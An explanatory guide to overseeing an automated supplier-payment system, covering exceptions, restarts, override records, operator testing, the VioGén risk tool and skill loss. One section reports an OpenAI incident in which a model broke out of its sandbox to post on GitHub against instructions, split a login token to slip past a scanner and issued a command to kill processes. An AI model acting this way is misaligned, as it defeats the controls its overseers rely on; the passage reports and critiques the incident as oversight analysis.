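An exception procedure tends to be quicker than changing the rules, so people will use it for ordinary problems if nobody objects. An unusual number of exceptions is a first warning of this. If a company normally has two a year and they occur at random, it would expect three in the same month less than once in 1,000 months. However, one flood can cause three exceptions in an evening, so the company should count all the exceptions from one event as one.

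A better sign is that two unrelated events lead to the same exception for the same reason. Nobody could have been expected to have a procedure ready for the first event, but after the second the company knows that the problem recurs and can write a procedure, test it on past cases and stop using the exception. The NRC made a similar distinction in 1982, when it said that its exception wasn't for situations where a plant had time to get its licence amended.

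Staff may also start to count on the exception. A buyer might promise a supplier payment to a new account by tonight because the director "always signs these". If the director has approved the last fifteen requests, they may all have been justified, or he may have stopped reading them. The company could test this by occasionally sending him a request with a made-up emergency, just as it tests the operator with false invoices.

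The reasons people give for exceptions can show what to fix. If most happen while the purchasing clerk is on holiday, the company should train a second clerk to enter account changes.

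## Resuming work, keeping records and checking overrides

After the operator stops a payment or the whole system, someone has to decide when normal work can resume. Someone also has to check whether she was right to stop it, and whether she is failing to stop other payments she should.

### Who restarts the system

Our company's authority table lets the operator stop the system, but only the finance director can restart it. By the time she decides, she may have spent the afternoon on the phone with unpaid suppliers, which would make it hard for her to judge calmly whether the fault is gone.

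Suppose she stopped the system because it was misreading account numbers. Before the director restarts it, he should know what caused the fault and who fixed it. Staff should have tested the repaired system, disconnected from the bank, on the invoices it misread and on a few hundred ordinary ones. If nobody can find the cause, he could restart it only for accounts the company has paid before, since a misread number would rarely match one. Either way, he should release the waiting payments in small groups and decide beforehand what would make him stop again.

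OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a restart of this kind. During limited internal use, a model OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods did things that the company's tests hadn't revealed. In one case, its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and reassembled them later.

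After pausing internal use of the model, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and let users see more of what the model had done. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, so OpenAI restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention.

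The replay is worth copying, but OpenAI's account of it is incomplete. OpenAI writes "we concluded" without saying who decided or what result would have kept the model switched off. It gives no counts, and it rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity, including a command to kill every process the model could reach on one machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. A few quiet weeks in one setting also prove little, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month.

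When the new monitor pauses a session, the user can resume it if they judge the alarm to be false. This saves time, but the user wants the task finished and may dismiss a real alarm. For the same reason, our company wouldn't let a buyer who is waiting for a delivery release the payment for it.

### Undoing what has already happened

After the commit point, the company needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effects of the old one. Accountants do this when they correct a wrong entry by adding an opposite one instead of erasing it.

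| What happened | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The company paid a real supplier twice | Deduct the amount from the next invoice | Very little |
| The company paid a fraudster | Ask the bank to recall the money | The whole loss, if the fraudster has moved it |
| The system refused a valid invoice | Pay at once, with interest | The rent the supplier missed in the meantime |
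| A false account number entered a supplier's record | Restore the old number and check every payment made since | Payments that have already gone |
| An email gave a supplier's account number to a stranger | Warn the supplier | The stranger still has the number |

Information is especially hard to take back. OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub post, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that had found the post and used its idea. This did little harm because the post contained a good idea, but a leaked password would have spread just as fast.

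A compensating action can also be a mistake. If the operator deducts 10,000 from a supplier's next invoice because the company seems to have paid twice, but one of the payments bounced, the supplier ends up 10,000 short. The operator should check the bank's records first. Any correction that sends out more money needs the same approvals as a new payment.

### What to write down

For the payment that the operator held on Monday, the record might look like this.

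| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original output | Pay 10,000 to the new account on the invoice |
| Trigger | The payee check returned "no match" |
| Action | Held, escalated, then paid to the account on record |
| Author | Operator (hold and change); finance director (approval) |
| Reason | "Two calls unanswered. The email asks us not to phone." |
| Time | Held 10:00, escalated 14:00, paid 15:10 |
| Result | Supplier confirmed on Wednesday that it had not changed banks |

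The software can fill in most of this, but people have to supply the reason, and an auditor would learn almost nothing from "looked suspicious". Similarly, according to an article on Mondaq, a record that someone "approved" may not show what information they had or whether they evaluated the case independently. The company should therefore keep a copy of the case file as the operator saw it.

The result is the easiest entry to forget, because it may arrive weeks later. The software could reopen each case after 30 days and prompt her to record what happened.

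Anyone who changed a payment to steal money would also want to change the record. Tallam proposes tamper-evident records, in which any later change can be detected. A common way to do this is to store with each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone edits an old entry, the codes after it no longer match.

Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, according to Ben, who blogs for the software vendor Grepture. The Digital Omnibus postponed this and other duties, but companies have a reason to start early, because they can't create logs retroactively when a regulator asks for them.

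The duty covers logs that the system generates automatically. These might show that a payment stopped at ten o'clock, but not that the supplier's phone went unanswered. Six months is also short for a payments company, because an annual audit may uncover a fraud that is nearly a year old. Our company could keep its override records until the auditors have signed off that year's accounts, then delete personal details it no longer needs.

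### Two operators, one test

Suppose the company gives two operators the same 1,000 payments, 50 of which it knows are bad. Operator A stops 10 payments and operator B stops 120.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payments stopped | 9 | 45 |
| Good payments stopped | 1 | 75 |
| Bad payments missed | 41 | 5 |
| Cost of stopping good payments, at 200 each | 200 | 15,000 |
| Cost of missing bad payments, at 10,000 each | 410,000 | 50,000 |
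| Total cost of errors | 410,200 | 65,000 |

A's errors cost more than six times as much as B's, even though A made more correct decisions overall, 958 against 920. A manager who counted only how often each operator's stops were justified would still prefer A, because 90% of A's stops were justified, compared with 37.5% of B's. Blocking all 1,000 payments unread would have cost the company 190,000, less than half as much as A's errors.

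B has real skill, since stopping 120 payments at random would catch only about six bad ones. A may have some too, since nine of A's ten stops were right. Perhaps A recognises fraud but acts only when almost certain. If so, explaining what missing a fraudulent payment costs might help A more than another course on forged invoices.

The ranking depends on how many of the payments are bad. If one in 1,000 were bad, A's habits would cost about 8 per payment and B's about 17. Their costs are equal at roughly one bad payment in 460. The company should therefore test people on the kind of cases they will handle, which for our operator are mainly payments that set off a trigger.

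Fifty bad payments are enough to tell A from B, but too few to measure B's miss rate precisely. B missed 10% of them, and its true rate could easily be from 3% to 22%.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Organisations rarely know in advance which cases are bad, so they may instead count how often people agree with the system. The best-known such figure comes from VioGén, which Spanish police have used since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, and the software returns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes the power to raise the level as a safeguard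 against inaccurate scores, and VioGén as likely to be high-risk under the AI Act.

The EDPS reports that officers followed the system in 95% of cases and attributes the figure to an external audit by Eticas, but Eticas took it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Officials gave about the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which reprints a *New York Times* investigation. Spain introduced a new version of the system in January 2025 and plans to revise its risk indicators, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026), so the figure may not describe current practice.

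Officers who agree with the software 95% of the time may be delegating their judgement to it, as Eticas concludes, but the agreement rate doesn't prove it. In our test, an operator who agreed with the AI system on 950 of the 1,000 payments could have error costs of zero, by stopping exactly the 50 bad payments, or 510,000, by stopping 50 good ones instead.

It would be more useful to know what happened when officers should have disagreed. According to Interior Ministry figures in *The Star*, about 8% of women with a "negligible" score and 14% with a "low" one reported further harm. The *New York Times* found the scores of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, and 55 were negligible or low. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. About 83% of active cases have scores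 this low, a larger share than among the women killed, so the score seems to carry some information. But many women in danger still received low scores, which officers had the power to correct.

Eticas cites a better sign of overreliance. Officers reportedly relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload, although a heavier workload did not make the software more accurate.

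Telling officers to disagree more often wouldn't necessarily help. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) examines predictions by police in England and Wales, who have little support beyond a flawed questionnaire. The predictions were poor, and in some cases worse than chance. More skilled officers improved their predictions by using information from outside the questionnaire, but less skilled officers used it in ways that made theirs worse.

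### Planted cases, second reviews and drills

A company can measure its operator's mistakes directly by planting cases whose answers it already knows. The EDPS describes one example, Threat Image Projection, which airports use. The software inserts realistic images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, and the screener immediately learns whether they caught each one.

Our company could add a false invoice to the queue every week or so. If the operator releases it, software would remove it before it reaches the bank. The company should also plant some good payments that look suspicious, such as one to a supplier that really has changed banks. Otherwise the operator could get a perfect score by stopping everything. Even a perfect score should be interpreted with caution, because someone who misses 10% of bad payments will still catch twenty in a row about one time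 in eight.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that someone who misses a planted case could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers might reuse it to rate staff, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of its purpose. If the operator's bonus depended on how many payments she stopped, she would stop more legitimate ones.

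A colleague can provide another check by reviewing the case, either after seeing the operator's decision or without seeing it. The EDPS notes that withholding the decision keeps it from influencing the colleague. Both reviewers can still share a source of error. Judges can act as a check on VioGén, but in 2016 a Spanish judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order partly because VioGén had scored her risk as "negligible". The judge also cited her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

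Reviewing a random sample of released payments takes little work but finds few bad ones. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including one. The company should sample suspicious payments more heavily, but still include some random ones in case its idea of "suspicious" is wrong.

Drills can test things that old cases don't show. Twice a year, the company could announce a pretend fault on a busy afternoon, time how long the operator takes to stop the system and the director takes to answer, and check whether staff can pay an urgent bill by hand. The drill should include the restart and the check against the bank's records. Otherwise, staff will do these for the first time during a real fault, with hundreds of suppliers waiting.

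### How overseers lose their skill

An operator who does well in these tests today may do badly in two years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills it requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people skilled and leaves them the rare cases that need the most skill. Before our company had its AI system, the operator read hundreds of invoices a month and knew what each supplier's normally looked like, but now she sees only the unusual ones.

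The paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment. Some of that research is close to her situation, such as the finding that experienced programmers overseeing coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence is more distant, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither finding shows how much worse someone becomes at checking invoices after a year.

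Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could produce more outputs like that, which would be even harder to check properly.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. That makes adapting harder, but people may still manage it with practice.

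*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, is more hopeful about the remedy. It describes this kind of skill loss as the most visible harm to learners, because they do worse on assessments they used to pass, and in principle the simplest to treat, by bringing back the lost practice. Our company should test the operator before it switches the AI system on, so that it has an earlier result against which to notice a decline. She could then process invoices without the system one morning a month. On other days, she could write down her own decision before seeing the system's proposal.

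Rotating staff between jobs also preserves skill, but nobody must hold the powers of both jobs at once. If the operator takes over from the purchasing clerk for a month, she must give up her power to release payments during that time.

### Warning signs

Most of these checks take planning, but a manager can learn something from the override log in half an hour. If it shows no overrides, one reason may be what managers reward. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients. According to the EDPS, many employees processed the notices without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

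Each sign below can also have an innocent explanation, so the last column suggests where to look before blaming anyone.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides for months | The triggers rarely fire, managers discourage overrides, or staff have stopped looking | Whether the operator catches planted cases |
| Identical reasons in every record | Staff paste in a stock phrase because the form requires one | Whether she can explain three recent cases from the file |
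| Pauses that outlast their time limit | Nobody owns the case, or the reviewer has too many | Who received the alert, and how many cases were waiting |
| Exceptions that increase each month | A recurring problem has no approved procedure, or the exception is quicker than the normal route | Which reasons recur in unrelated events |
| Reviews that get shorter while approvals stay level | Fatigue or habit | Whether the cases have become easier |
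| Results left blank | Nobody follows up after the decision | Whose job it is to fill them in |
| A second stop soon after a restart | Someone restarted the system without fixing the cause | What the director knew when he approved the restart |
| One person making nearly all the changes to payments | Colleagues don't know the procedure, or that person is misusing it | Where the money went |
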